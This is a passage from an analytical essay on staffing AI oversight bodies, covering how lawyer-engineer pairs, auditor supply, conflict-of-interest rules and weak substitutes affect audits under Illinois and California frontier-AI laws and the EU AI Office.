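| The office looks for another person with both skills | 68% | 71% |
| It pairs a lawyer with one of 200 engineers | 2% | 31% |
| It tries to pair, but only 30 engineers would accept the pay | 55% | 63% |
| It pairs as in the second row, but the pair does half as well in a third of the work | 2% | 49% |

Pairing a lawyer with an engineer removes most of the scarcity when each skill is easy to find separately. It helps much less when engineers themselves are scarce. The third row assumes that a lawyer working without an engineer adds nothing beyond what existing colleagues do.

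The Commission already puts both kinds of specialist on mixed case teams, where neither has to know the other's field well. Having both skills is therefore preferred but not required for most of these posts. An office with well over 100 staff may not need a second recruit if one of its current engineers can join the case.

A lawyer and an engineer working as a pair do worse when there is no time to consult. Suppose a company's engineer says in a hearing that the office's test is irrelevant because it gave the model tools that customers don't have. Somebody must see at once whether this is true and whether it matters legally. The office's lawyer may not notice that the answer is evasive, and its engineer may not notice that the company has just conceded a legal point, so they may fail to interrupt at the right moment even if both are in the room.

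Deadlines cause a similar problem. If each exchange between the two takes two working days and a reply needs six exchanges, consultation alone takes 12 working days. That hardly matters in a year-long investigation, but they will miss a ten-day deadline.

Even so, the office should rarely wait for someone with both skills. With these numbers, pairing two people is better unless together they would do less than about 96% of what that person would do alone. With practice, each also learns some of the other's field, so an office that starts with pairs may later have several people who can lead a case alone. It will then lose many of them because contracts are limited to six years.

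### Who can audit an AI company?

Illinois has created demand for auditors. In July 2026 its governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its strictest rules apply to "large frontier developers", companies that use more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028 each must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's safety requirements. Similar laws in California and New York do not require this (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

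The Act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but it does not require a licence or a particular degree. The requirement applies to the audit firm, so an accountancy firm could use its own auditors to check records and contract a safety researcher to judge the technical evidence, the same solution as pairing a lawyer with an engineer.

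Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) nevertheless predicts that the rules will shrink the pool of auditors considerably at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or financial independence. The firm advises companies to start looking for an auditor early and to consider cybersecurity auditors, who could learn about frontier models before 2028. The firm has a commercial interest in making the matter sound urgent, but its reasoning is plausible.

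The shortage will probably be worst in the first year. Suppose ten companies qualify and each audit takes six people three months. That is 15 person-years of work, so 15 people could do it all if the companies spread their audits evenly over the year. If all ten want their audit in the first three months, they need 60 people at once.

California's AB 1405, signed in September 2026, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may check the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registration is easy under the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor pays a fee and supplies information such as a short description of its services, any accreditations and its audit procedures, but takes no examination. The register must state that a listing is not an endorsement.

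AB 1405 will exclude few competent auditors. It sets rules for audits that other laws require, but doesn't itself require anyone to hire an auditor. A companion law, SB 813, covers organisations that verify whether AI systems comply with state law, according to CIO Dive.

California also judges competence by the audit team as a whole, which must have the necessary skills, including any specialised expertise. Licensed accountants count as meeting the law's standards of competence and independence if they follow their profession's own rules. These rules make it easier for a large accountancy firm to enter the market, and could let one safety specialist work on several of its audits.

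### Former employees as auditors

The people who know frontier AI systems best have often worked for the companies that build them. They know where the records are, which tests are easy to pass and what an engineer might leave out of an answer. They may also have friends at those companies, own shares in them or hope to work there again.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other | No interest that could reasonably be expected to impair independence |
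| Payment | Must not depend on the results | Reasonable payment is acceptable |
| Former employees | No specific ban, but the report must disclose conflicts of interest | No one who, in the past 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit |
| Future employment | No specific ban | No seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit |

These rules exclude fewer people than one might expect. In Illinois, a self-employed auditor who owns shares in a company can't audit it. An employee of a large audit firm who owns the same shares seems only to have to disclose them, because the ban applies to the firm. A careful firm would still keep her off the audit or have her sell the shares.

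California's 12-month rule mostly causes delay. Suppose 100 people who recently left AI companies would work as auditors, and 40 of them came from the same company. Even if all 40 had relevant jobs there, the other 60 could audit that company immediately, and the 40 could join them within a year. In the meantime, the 40 could audit its competitors. But their knowledge of their old employer's systems would become less current during that year, which matters in a field that changes this fast.

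A company may not want a competitor's former engineer to read its unredacted safety documents. Illinois lets it restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to read the documents on its premises. Since the company also chooses its auditor, it can favor a firm that doesn't employ competitors' former engineers. The pool of people companies will accept as auditors may therefore be much smaller than the pool the law allows.

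In 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments to "further restrict the revolving door" between auditors and the companies they audit. One later draft barred an auditor from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing any company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The final law omits the first rule and narrows the second. That leaves more people eligible to work as auditors, but it also lets an auditor apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends.

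AI companies may soon compete with audit firms for the same experts. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. These promises are voluntary, so a company that can't find suitable evaluators can wait, admit fewer or lower its standard. An embedded evaluator would learn things that an annual visitor would miss, but might become less independent after a year working alongside the staff. Replacing evaluators regularly would reduce that risk but increase the number of experts needed.

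### When someone will fill the post anyway

When a legal duty has a deadline, an employer is likely to fill the post even if a qualified person declines it. An Illinois company needs a signed audit report every year, so if the best auditor isn't available, it will probably hire a worse one. Both $q$ and $d$ are then close to zero, and the contribution is about $T(1-s)$, which depends mainly on how good the substitute is.

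Suppose a company has departed from the Act's requirements in ten serious ways. Without an audit, employees and journalists would expose two of them. With a good lead auditor eight come to light, and with a weak one three. The good auditor adds six and the weak one adds only one, so

$$s = \frac{3-2}{8-2} \approx 0.17$$

and the good auditor contributes 83% of her output, even though somebody was certain to take the job. A weak audit could also be worse than none. If a favourable report persuaded employees and journalists to stop looking, so that only one problem came to light, $s$ would be −0.17 and her contribution 117%.

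These numbers are invented, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. The real difference between good and weak auditors may be smaller, because outsiders could notice a careless audit. The Act requires each report to describe its methods, list the people involved and carry the lead auditor's signature, although the company can redact parts of the published version.

The law doesn't guarantee that every audit takes place. Latham & Watkins put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that, so a company that couldn't find an auditor in time might skip the audit and risk the penalty.

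The AI Act gives the European Commission duties and powers, but the Commission's AI Office still had important vacancies a year before its enforcement powers began. A vacancy there probably means fewer or shallower investigations. Hiring a weak investigator could be worse, because losing a badly prepared case may make the office more reluctant to bring the next one. Someone who can run a sound case may therefore contribute a lot even if the office could hire someone else.

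In Illinois, companies choose and pay their own auditors, so the best auditor will not necessarily get the work. Companies can't make payment depend on the results, but they can hire a more lenient firm the following year. An auditor whom no company hires contributes nothing, like a cyber specialist with a security clearance when the US centre has no vacancy.

She might do as much good by working for the state. The companies must send redacted reports to the Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and an official who could recognise a weak audit might improve all of them. If her scrutiny led each of ten weak auditors to find two more problems, she would add 20, as many as she would by leading four audits that each found five more problems than a weak auditor's. But the Act does not require either office to employ such a person.
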